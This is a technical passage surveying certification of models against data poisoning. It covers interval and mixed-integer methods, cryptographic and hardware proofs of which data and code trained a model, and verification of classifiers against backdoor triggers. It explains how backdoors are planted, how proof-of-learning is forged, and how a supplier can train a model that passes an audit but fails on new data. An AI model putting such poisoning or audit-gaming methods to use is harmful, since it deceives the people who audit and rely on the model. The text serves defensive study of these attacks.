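Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) runs this procedure on sets instead of single values. After each step t it keeps a set Θ⁽ᵗ⁾ that contains every θ⁽ᵗ⁾ that training on any D′ in T(D) could have reached. The cheapest choice is a separate interval for each parameter. At the start, all the intervals have zero width, because training begins from known values. Each step then has four parts:

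1. Pass every example in the batch through the model, using intervals for the parameters and, if the attacker may alter inputs or labels slightly, for those as well. The result is an interval for each output.
2. Work backwards from the outputs to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. Combine the gradients. For each parameter, add up the gradient intervals as if nobody had touched the current batch, then add the n largest amounts by which altering a single example could push the sum.
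4. Subtract α times the resulting average from the parameter intervals.

If an untouched example i in a batch of b has a gradient of at most uᵢ, and an altered one at most vᵢ, the third part gives an upper bound on the average gradient of

(1/b) · (u₁ + … + u_b + the n largest of the differences vᵢ − uᵢ).

The lower bound is computed the same way. The uᵢ already include the effect of tampering in earlier batches, because they hold for every parameter value in the current intervals.

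After the last step, the developer checks P on the final set. For a classifier, this means passing a test input through the model with the final parameter intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted tampering could have changed the prediction. The check is sound because the final set contains every model that training could have produced, but it is incomplete because the set also contains models that no training run could produce.

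When replacements can be arbitrary, a new example with enormous values can have an enormous gradient, so no finite interval would cover every possible replacement. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip each entry of each example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. At worst, n replacements can then remove the n most helpful gradients and add nκ in the wrong direction. Clipping is common in training with differential privacy, but it changes M, and the certificate covers only models trained with clipping.

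### Two steps by hand

Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts wx, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient for one example is x(wx − y). Every batch contains both training examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Training starts at w = 0 and takes two steps with α = 0.1. On clean data, w is 0.25 after the first step and 0.4375 after the second. The attacker may move one of the two labels by up to 0.5.

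At w = 0 the gradients are −1 and −4, which add up to −5. Moving the first label by 0.5 changes the sum by 0.5, and moving the second by the same amount changes it by 1, because its input is 2. Only one label can move, so AGT allows for the larger change. The sum therefore lies in [−6, −4] and the average in [−3, −2], so the first step takes w into [0.20, 0.30].

In the second step, the first example's gradient is w − 1, which lies in [−0.8, −0.7], and the second's is 4w − 4, which lies in [−3.2, −2.8]. Their sum lies in [−4, −3.5], or in [−5, −2.5] once a label may move, and the average is in [−2.5, −1.25]. Subtracting a tenth of that from [0.20, 0.30] gives

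w in [0.325, 0.55].

The exact range is [0.35, 0.525]. Raising the second label to 2.5 gives the upper end, and lowering it to 1.5 gives the lower end.

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the prediction at x = 2 is at most 1.08. This is true, since the prediction can't exceed 2 × 0.525 = 1.05. But AGT's intervals allow 2 × 0.55 = 1.10, so it can't prove the bound. The 0.55 comes from starting the second step at w = 0.30 while using a gradient computed at w = 0.20, and no single run does both. The toy loan model's false alarm had the same cause.

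In this example, each further step multiplies the width of the interval by 1.25 and adds 0.1. After ten steps, AGT gives [−0.72, 2.61], which is too wide to show that w is positive, although the exact range is [0.75, 1.13]. Lorenz and colleagues explain that subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths, so the parameter intervals can never shrink, even when the real training run has converged.

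### What the interval version can certify

Sosnin and colleagues report four larger experiments with interval bounds, which first appeared in the 2024 paper. The limit of n tampered examples applies to each batch, so a certificate covers an attacker who alters n examples in every batch. But the developer can promise protection against only n tampered examples in the whole dataset, because with a larger total, more than n might land in the same batch.

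| Task | Examples in dataset | Part trained under attack | Batch size | Epochs | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Networks of various sizes, such as one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 100 to 10,000 | 1 | Small changes to inputs and labels |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 | Flipped labels |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | 97,477 | Dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 | Changed inputs, labels or both |
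| Steering angles (Udacity) | 31,573 | Dense layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 | Slightly changed labels |

In the electricity experiment, the bounds on the model's error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, where a fixed number of tampered examples has less weight in the average.

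The retinal experiment is the closest to a real decision. The researchers trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out Drusen, the rarest disease class. They then fine-tuned the network's dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them untrusted Drusen images. With fewer than about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the Drusen scans, the certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. Within that limit, the developer knows that fine-tuning on the untrusted data can't lower the model's accuracy on the test set. Changes to the images weakened the guarantee more. Certified accuracy fell below the accuracy before fine-tuning when the attacker could alter about 500 scans by slightly more than 0.02 per input value.

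In the driving experiment, fine-tuning on a video with difficult lighting improved the steering predictions. However, the bound on their error loosened as the attacker was allowed to alter more labels, and the rate depended strongly on how much the attacker could change each label.

On MNIST, the voting method gave stronger guarantees than AGT at every number of flipped labels tested, but its 3,000-model ensemble took many hours, while AGT took only a few seconds. AGT also beat randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method for linear models, but only when few labels were flipped. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AGT because its intervals are especially loose for problems with more than two classes. The digits first had to be compressed to 32 features, which is safe only because the attacker in this test couldn't alter the images.

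Training while computing the intervals usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. For deeper networks, Sosnin and colleagues can tighten the bounds in the first part of each step with CROWN, a method from work on evasion that bounds a network's output by linear functions. Plain intervals are sometimes tighter in wide, shallow networks, so in the 2024 experiments they computed both and kept the tighter bound for each value.

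The 2024 paper presents AGT as a way to certify training without modifying it. This is formally correct for bounded change, but useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer epochs than developers would normally choose. The MNIST model took three gradient steps in total because each batch was the entire dataset. A language model takes many thousands of steps, and these experiments provide no evidence that the intervals would still be useful after that many.

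### Exact steps with intervals in between

The same weakness limits FullCert, an earlier interval method by Lorenz and colleagues. It assumes the attacker can change every training input by up to ε, and it can also cover changes to test inputs. Their later method, MIBP-Cert, computes each training step exactly and uses intervals only between steps.

In the two-step example, ordinary algebra is enough. Writing y₁ and y₂ for the possibly altered labels and collecting the terms in w turns the update into

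new w = 0.75w + 0.05(y₁ + 2y₂).

Now w appears only once. With w in [0.20, 0.30] and y₁ + 2y₂ in [4, 6], the second step gives [0.35, 0.525], which is the exact range and proves the claim about 1.08. A neural network has too many nonlinear pieces for such a rearrangement, so MIBP-Cert passes the whole step to a solver as a mixed-integer program. Unlike the programs for trained networks, this one contains products of unknowns, because the weights and the values they multiply are both uncertain. The solver must find the minimum and maximum of each parameter separately, so a model with m parameters requires solving 2m such problems per step.

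Lorenz and colleagues compared the three methods on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaved half circles. The entries are certified accuracies, averaged over several random seeds.

| Maximum change to each input value | FullCert | AGT (2024 version) | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

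The extra work doesn't help when the changes are tiny, but it raises certified accuracy by about ten percentage points when the maximum change is 0.01. On a small breast-cancer dataset with the same maximum change, certified accuracy rose from 38% with FullCert to 51%.

A solver also accepts more specific threat models. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 people over 50, in which some had skipped questions about their mental health. They let each missing answer take any valid value and found that 98.6% of the test predictions would stay the same whatever the answers had been. When they assumed instead that respondents might have rated their mental health one grade too high, the figure was 91.5%. There is no attacker here, but the property has the same form. (The model itself was poor, with an accuracy of 56.3% even if every answer was taken at face value.)

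The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Over the first two training steps, the solver examined 4 branches of its search tree with batches of 10 examples and a maximum change of 0.01, but 174,552 branches with batches of 100 and a maximum change of 0.1.

### The whole run as one program

Even MIBP-Cert loses information between steps, because intervals can't record which parameter values occur together. Sosnin and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 paper by putting an entire training run into one optimization problem. They used 128 points from a dataset like Two-Moons, a model with ten parameters, 14 training steps and an attacker who could flip one label.

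| Method | Total width of the parameter intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact program for 1 step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact programs for 5 steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| One exact program for all 14 steps | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Oddly, the largest program was much faster than the series of medium-sized ones. Because only 128 flips were possible, the researchers could also check the result by retraining on every tampered dataset. Some flip reached each end of each parameter's interval. A small gap remained when they certified predictions, because a box of intervals includes combinations of parameter values that no flip produces.

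In February 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, closed that gap by including the test as well. For the two-step example, the program would be to maximise 2w₂, the prediction at x = 2, subject to

s₁ and s₂ are each 0 or 1, and s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1

|y₁ − 1| ≤ 0.5s₁ and |y₂ − 2| ≤ 0.5s₂

w₁ = 0.05(y₁ + 2y₂)

w₂ = 0.75w₁ + 0.05(y₁ + 2y₂).

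The variables s₁ and s₂ record which label the attacker has altered. The next line limits the alteration, and the last two are the training steps. The solver returns a maximum of 1.05, which proves the claim. The maximum occurs at s₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2.5, which is the worst attack. For a classifier, the program has another yes-or-no variable for each test example, and the solver maximises the number of mistakes. If the model had hidden layers, the program would also need an on-off variable for every neuron, for every example in the batch, at every step.

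The method is sound and complete for the run it encodes, provided that the solver finishes. If time runs out first, any solution found so far is still an attack that would work, and the solver's current upper bound on the damage is still a valid certificate. The true worst-case damage lies between the damage from the best attack found and that upper bound.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method only on models with a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per instance:

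| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two kinds of flower) | 80 | 4 | 8 examples replaced arbitrarily |
| Halfmoons (artificial) | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | Flipped labels |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | 50 labels moved by up to 0.5 |

On Diabetes, the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of converging. On Halfmoons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For six or more, its bound was still sound but not exact.

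Those Halfmoons proofs go only slightly beyond brute force. A routine added to speed up the search retrains the model on many candidate attacks at once, and it can try every combination of up to about four flips. Four flips among 100 labels allow about 3.9 million combinations and five allow about 75 million, which is a lot of retraining but conceivable for a model this small. The solver has a clearer advantage when the attacker can change values continuously, as on Diabetes, because there is no finite list of attacks to try.

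The older, incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these settings. This is consistent with the MIBP-Cert results, which included good certificates for small input changes on Iris, because the attacks here are much stronger for the size of the data. Eight replaced flowers could make up 40% of a batch of 20. For now, interval methods need large datasets to give any useful guarantee, while exact methods can finish only on small ones.

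### What has to stay fixed

All of these methods assume that training starts from fixed parameters, processes the examples in a fixed order and uses hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps) that the attacker can't influence. Sosnin and colleagues note that their framework could relax these assumptions, but this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

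Fixing the initial parameters ties the certificate to one random seed. A bank that retrains its loan model with a new seed needs a new certificate, even if the archive hasn't changed. The assumption also excludes an attacker who chooses the seed or tampers with the starting weights. This matters most for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model, so the retinal and driving results hold only if nobody poisoned the pretraining.

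AGT could start from intervals instead of exact values, but the extra width would grow along with the rest. If w started anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1] in the two-step example, the interval after two steps would be [0.17, 0.71] instead of [0.325, 0.55]. Gradient descent actually reduces the influence of the starting value here, by a quarter at each step, but the intervals magnify it by a quarter. Covering all the random starting points of a real network this way would probably leave nothing to certify. A developer could certify several seeds separately, at the cost of one run each, but the result would cover only those seeds. Other researchers reason about probability distributions instead, as in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which appeared in October. (An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are.)

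Assuming a fixed order rules out more than shuffling, because each replacement must occupy the same place in the same batch as the example it replaces. If the training program forms batches by position in the file, inserting one record can move many later ones into other batches, as it can with the groups in the voting method. The certificate doesn't cover this. The same problem arises if a filter removes duplicates before training, because a poisoned record can make the filter remove a clean one.

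When every batch is the whole dataset, as in the MNIST experiment, the order of the examples makes no difference. With smaller batches, AGT would need gradient bounds that hold for any batch the attacker could arrange, including one made up of the dataset's most extreme examples. The exact method would need variables that assign examples to batches. For the Iris run, with 80 examples, four batches per epoch and four epochs, a direct encoding would add 1,280 yes-or-no variables to the 80 that record which examples the attacker has replaced.

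The assumption about hyperparameters is the easiest to break by accident. Developers usually try several learning rates and keep the one that works best on held-out data, or stop training when the held-out error stops falling. If some of the held-out data comes from the same untrusted source, the attacker can influence the choice through the data alone. A certificate for the chosen setting then does not cover the possibility that clean data would have led to a different one. One remedy is to certify every setting the developer might have chosen and rely on the weakest result, so a search over 20 settings would take 20 certified runs. Treating the learning rate as an interval would need only one run but would give much looser bounds. If α could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2 in the worked example, w would lie in [0.20, 0.60] after a single step, an interval four times as wide as before.

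None of these threat models covers an attacker who can edit the configuration file or the training code, because such an attacker can replace M itself. Ruling out these edits requires evidence of which code and settings produced the model.

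## Proving which data and code produced a model

The certificates in the last section assume that the developer really ran the procedure M on the dataset D with the stated settings. A bank that buys its loan model from a supplier gets a file of parameters θ and has only the supplier's word for the rest. The bank wants evidence that

θ = M(D, r),

where M includes the code and hyperparameters, the supplier has committed to D, and r is the record of all the random choices in the run.

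A cryptographic commitment is a short string that someone computes from data and a secret random number, and it reveals nothing about the data. Its maker can later open it by disclosing both, but cannot find different data that fit the same string. (The hashes published with some web datasets also fix the data, but anyone can test a guess against them.)

The supplier must show that it knows a D, an r and a θ that open its commitments and satisfy the equation. Showing that such values exist would not be enough, because a commitment is much shorter than a dataset, so many datasets fit the same commitment, even though nobody can find two that do. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, illustrate the difference between existence and knowledge with SHA-256. Its hashes have 256 bits, so some 257-bit inputs must share a hash,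 but this doesn't give anyone an example. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method for training decision trees, therefore requires that anyone whose proof passes knows a suitable dataset and model.

Unlike the poisoning property, this equation has no perturbation set. It concerns how the supplier made the model and places no condition on its behavior. If D contains poisoned records, M learns from them and the equation still holds. But the equation rules out an edited configuration file or a swapped dataset. It can also connect a poisoning certificate for M and D to the file the bank receives.

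### Re-running parts of the training

The obvious check is to train the model again and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original training, and the comparison usually fails even when everyone is honest. Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that identical code and data can produce different weights on each run. One cause is that the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In a common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 to it twice gives 2048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2050. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The resulting small differences can grow with each training step.

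In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a cheaper check called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the parameters every k steps, along with a record of the data and settings used in between. The verifier picks some of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the k steps and accepts if

‖θ̂ₜ₊ₖ − θₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

where θ̂ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result and θₜ₊ₖ is the developer's next checkpoint. The tolerance δ allows for hardware differences, and restarting from saved checkpoints stops them from accumulating. The original experiments went up to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters.

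A verifier who re-runs only some intervals can miss tampering. If the developer falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals and the verifier re-ran 20 at random, the verifier would have about an 82% chance of missing all ten. Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run the largest updates instead, but a developer who knows this rule can keep the false updates small.

An attacker can also exploit the tolerance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues started from a finished model, invented checkpoints leading up to it, and slightly altered the training data until each invented step reproduced within δ. This took less work than real training. A year later, Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took even less work and succeeded under more settings of the check. They concluded that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning would require progress on open problems in learning theory. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable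 AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) count proof-of-learning among the low-overhead methods that give only statistical guarantees. They also describe replicated execution, in which several providers do the same computation and a referee settles disputes. Only one provider needs to be honest, but honest providers must get matching results, so the providers must first remove the hardware's nondeterminism.

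### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the supplier can keep both D and θ secret. The prover first writes the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications become sums of products, and functions that are hard to express in this arithmetic, such as exponentials, become lookups in a table of valid input-output pairs.

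The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without computing it. For example, let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g over the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 4.

1. The prover sends p(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 4, picks a random number, say 5, and computes p(5) = 20.
2. The prover sends q(Y) = g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 20, picks another random number, say 3, and computes q(3) = 35.
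3. The verifier evaluates g itself once, at (5, 3), and also gets 35.

A prover who claimed the sum was 5 would have to send a polynomial other than 4X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random number from a very large range would almost certainly expose the false claim by the last step. A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds. In a training proof, the prover supplies the final value of g and proves that it agrees with the commitments.

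The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because training is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step. Balan and colleagues report that zkDL can prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Kaizen, which combines the proofs of many steps recursively, needs about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

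Recent systems can prove the fine-tuning of much larger models if it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one data-centre GPU. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so a 1,000-step run that takes a few minutes would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. Proving also takes a lot of memory, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. Proving one step on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to work through the layers one at a time.

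*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a similar system, VFT, whose proofs rule out inadmissible samples, skipped or reordered updates and changed hyperparameters. Xia and colleagues list VFT as taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and less than 0.2 seconds to verify. They don't give the model size, and they warn that figures from different systems aren't directly comparable. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass in the full training of a large language model.

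The verifier has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and, in some systems, a one-time setup by a third party. The supplier also has to reveal the model's architecture, because it is part of the public equations. M in the proved equation usually uses integers or fixed-point numbers instead of floating-point ones. This makes the run exactly repeatable, but a supplier who trains in floating point and proves a fixed-point version has proved something about a slightly different model.

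With ZKAudit, a provider first proves that its committed model resulted from training on its committed data. It can then prove its answers to an auditor's questions about either, such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work. Balan and colleagues report costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a comprehensive audit of how the model would have behaved under different conditions.

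### Hardware that signs a statement of what it ran

A third method is to have the training computer produce a signed record of what it did. AICert, a prototype by Aguirre (Future of Life Institute) and Millet (Mithril Security), does this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and important system files. It then binds the training code, configuration and data to the finished weights and signs the result. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

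This method does not require repeatable training, because the signed statement describes a run that has already happened. But the verifier must trust the hardware vendor and the security of the software on the machine. AICert used a virtual TPM on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so its users also had to trust Microsoft.

A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoned data, so Aguirre and Millet go too far when they say that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They say in the same article that the project had yet to address detecting poisoned data and models. In 2024 the prototype handled only fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it.

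| Method | What the verifier must trust | Largest model shown | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | That re-running some intervals would expose a forgery | ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters | Stored checkpoints, plus re-running part of the training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions, sometimes a trusted setup | 13 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the training step |
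| Attested hardware | Hardware vendor, software on the machine, sometimes a cloud provider | Fine-tuning prototype, size not given | No figure given; Xia and colleagues call trusted hardware fast |

### Why the random numbers belong in the record

Without a fixed r, the property would only require that some sequence of random choices leads from D to θ. A dishonest trainer could then search for a useful sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) collects attacks of this kind. Reordering the training batches can plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an attacker who chooses the neurons can make the model neglect a class. An attacker outside the company can influence these choices by compromising a software library or by predicting the seed, the starting value from which a random number generator computes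 all its numbers.

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine learning libraries and found several predictable seeds. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. TensorFlow Privacy, a library for differentially private training, seeds some of its noise from the system clock. An attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds has about ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond. With the right seed, the attacker can reproduce the noise and subtract it from the published results.

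The record has to specify the random number generator as well as the seed, because PyTorch, for example, uses different generators on CPUs and GPUs. The trainer should also not be free to choose the seed. In a standard cryptographic solution, the trainer would commit to D, M and a secret number, and the verifier would then reply with a random number. Training would use a seed r computed from both numbers. The trainer's number stays secret because anyone who knows r can remove the noise that protects the people in the data. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the trainer used the right seed without revealing it.

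Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that replaces insecure random number generators in PyTorch while a program runs. It raised the time for one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds in ordinary training, and by 16.5% in differentially private training, which is already slower. RNGGuard can also run statistical tests on the random numbers. Testing every tenth sequence roughly doubled the time for differentially private training, from 55 to 108 seconds. The tool protects honest developers from faulty or malicious libraries. It would not detect a trainer who tries a thousand seeds and keeps the most useful one, because the numbers from each seed would look equally random.

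### Audits that a bad model can pass

Even with a fixed r, the prover chooses D. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset that the prover cannot forge, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows what a dishonest provider can do when this assumption fails. It studies audits in which the provider uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret model is accurate, fair or differentially private.

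Suppose an auditor tests the loan model on 1,000 past applications from a public benchmark, and the supplier wants a model that refuses almost everyone. The supplier puts the 1,000 applications into the training data with their correct labels. For each numeric feature of each application, it also adds two copies labelled "refuse", one with that feature's value slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. It then trains a decision tree until each leaf contains only one class. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree classifies every audit application correctly but can approve a new application only if it is nearly identical to one of them. Because the supplier has followed the training procedure exactly, it can also prove that θ = M(D, r).

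The researchers tested a version of this attack on six public datasets. In one case, the model had over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. A similar attack on fairness audits produced models that treated two groups almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. Adding extra copies of the audit data to the training set was enough to pass Welch's t-test, a standard check for whether two samples have the same mean.

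Luck and colleagues' attack on differential privacy, which targets Confidential-DPproof, doesn't require the audit data. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide one record, assuming each person has only one. A provider who enters someone's record ten times weakens that person's protection but can still truthfully prove that the training added the declared noise. According to Liang and colleagues, Confidential-DPproof's proofs can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10.

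The researchers found that three of nine published protocols are vulnerable and that three more would be if they used public audit data, as their papers suggest. The protocols prove a result for one audit dataset, but the auditor wants to know how the model will perform on new data. The researchers found no errors in the cryptography.

To close this gap, they propose that the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws n fresh examples. The provider then proves the model's error rate on those. If the auditor wants a true error of at most t and accepts a measured error of up to t + δ, then a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ passes with a probability of at most

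2e^(−2nδ²).

With t = 5%, δ = 2% and 10,000 examples, a model with a true error above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor needs new examples for every audit, because the provider learns the old ones.

Liang and colleagues use the same order in zkLLMPoT, which proves a language model's loss on sequences that the auditor chooses after the commitment. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. Their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. This requires far less computation than proving a training run, but it gives no evidence about which data or code produced the model.

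Fresh audit data don't help with differential privacy, because a proof of private training concerns data that the provider supplies. To prevent duplicates, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in a dataset could sign their own record, and the provider could prove that every signature comes from a different person. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it stops other forgeries, to future work.

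### Signing the delivered file

At handover, the bank also needs to know that the file it received is the one the supplier released. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Security is usually defined by a game in which the attacker can get signatures on messages of their choice and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message.

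Models often consist of many large files. The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Sentry, a research system from 2025, does the hashing and verification on the GPU to save time.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows that the signer knew a certain key. It does not show that the contents are correct or safe. Some model formats can run code when a program loads them. If a malicious supplier signs a file containing harmful code, or a thief does so with a stolen key, the signature is valid and the code runs when the bank loads the model. The bank can then trace the file to the key's owner, who may not be the attacker.

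Signing the software used for training has the same limit. Prabhu and colleagues note that supply-chain tools such as Sigstore and in-toto can protect a library from malicious modification, but don't help if the library's own developers wrote insecure code. A supplier can also hide a backdoor in the model's parameters, and a bank that checks only signatures and provenance will not find it.

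## A backdoor hidden in a delivered model

Suppose the bank has only the finished loan model, with a valid signature and no proof of how the supplier trained it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but a backdoor need not lower that accuracy. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this threat for outsourced training. Its backdoored networks did as well as the best available ones on the customer's own training and validation data, and behaved badly only on inputs the attacker chose. To plant such a backdoor, an attacker usually stamps a small pattern on some of the training images, labels those images with the target class and trains the model as normal.

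### One trigger for every input

Most formal work on finding such backdoors deals with image classifiers, where the trigger is a small patch of pixels in a fixed place. Let p(x) be the image x with the patch p stamped on it, and X a set of test images that the model classifies correctly. The model has a backdoor for the target class t if

there is a p such that for every x in X: f(p(x), θ) = t.

The customer wants to prove the opposite for each class t:

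for every p of the permitted size, there is an x in X such that f(p(x), θ) ≠ t.

A single altered image is enough to refute local robustness, but a trigger must work on every image in X with the same patch. An attacker who needs a different patch for each image has evasion attacks but no trigger. The no-trigger property is therefore weaker than robustness. It holds for class t if X contains even one image that no patch can push into t. With 1,000 test images, a violation consists of 1,000 runs that share one patch, so this is a k-safety property with k = 1,000.

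The two quantifiers make the general problem harder than robustness. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that detecting a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks with ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, z), if the trigger's values come from a finite set. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a checker can't determine whether a trigger exists with a reasonable number of robustness queries. The problem is easier with a finite test set, because the checker can give the solver one copy of the network for each image.

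### Turning a failed proof into a trigger

Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, showed how to search for triggers with existing complete verifiers. Their tool allows a trigger to miss up to m of the test images, since real backdoors are rarely perfect. It works as follows:

1. Choose a test image, a position for the patch and a target class. Treat the pixels in the patch as unknowns and leave the rest of the image alone.
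2. Have the verifier try to prove that no pixel values put this image in the target class. If it succeeds, move on to the next class or position.
3. If the proof fails, the verifier returns pixel values that do put the image in the target class. Stamp them on the other test images. If they fail on at most m images, they are a trigger.
4. Otherwise, exclude these exact values and repeat the query.

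If the search finds no trigger for more than m images, VPN reports that the model is free of poisoning. This result is not always sound, because VPN treats a query that times out as if no trigger existed. VPN also tries each image's own class as a target. Harmless pixel values always satisfy that query, so step 4 can exclude them one by one until time runs out. Nine pixels with 256 levels each have 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations. Skipping the image's own class would fix this second problem.

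Sun and colleagues tested VPN on poisoned networks for MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs. They searched three of the networks directly for triggers, then tried the ones they found on larger networks trained on the same data. The success rate is the share of stamped images that the network assigns to the target class.

| Network | Size | Searched directly | Success rate of the triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
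| MNIST, fully connected | 10 layers of 10 neurons | Yes | 95.7% to 97.3% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 10 layers of 20 neurons | Yes | 85.8% to 94.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 75,242 parameters | No | 57.9% to 74.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 746,138 parameters | No | 39.9% to 81.1% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 139,515 parameters | Yes | Over 30% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 494,251 parameters | No | 60% |

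In the MNIST tests, VPN stopped at the first patch that worked on any one of 16 images, so it found patches with high success rates without searching for them. The traffic-sign search took the verifier 85 minutes.

Searching a small stand-in network saves a lot of computation, but a customer who has only the finished model may not have the data to train the stand-in. The search would also miss a backdoor that the supplier wrote directly into the large model's parameters.

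VPN also found triggers in clean networks. One patch sent 57.3% of images to the class "2" in one network and 68.2% in another, although nobody had tampered with the data. The no-trigger property describes only what a patch can do, so it can't distinguish a planted trigger from a weakness that arose in honest training. A customer may want to reject a network with either, but finding a trigger is not evidence that the supplier was dishonest. Sun and colleagues don't report any network that VPN proved free of triggers.

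### Proving that no trigger works often enough

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, obtained such proofs, with a statistical element. If a trigger works on 90% of all images, it works on all five images in a random sample at least 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, so at most 41% of such samples can be free of triggers. Pham and Sun repeatedly drew samples and tried to prove each one free of triggers. If they succeeded clearly more often than 41% of the time, a trigger with a 90% success rate was very unlikely to exist. For one small network and one target class, 95 samples were enough. They set the test's error rates at 1%, so the certificate is only a probability bound.

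To prove that a sample is free of triggers, their program tries each position for the patch. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in 676 places. At each one, the program places linear bounds on the network's behaviour and works out, for each image, which conditions the nine pixels would have to meet to act as a trigger. The same nine pixel values must work for all five images, so a solver can combine the conditions. If they contradict one another, no trigger exists at that position. If they don't, there may be a real trigger, or the loose bounds may have caused a false alarm, so the program tries to construct a trigger by numerical optimisation.

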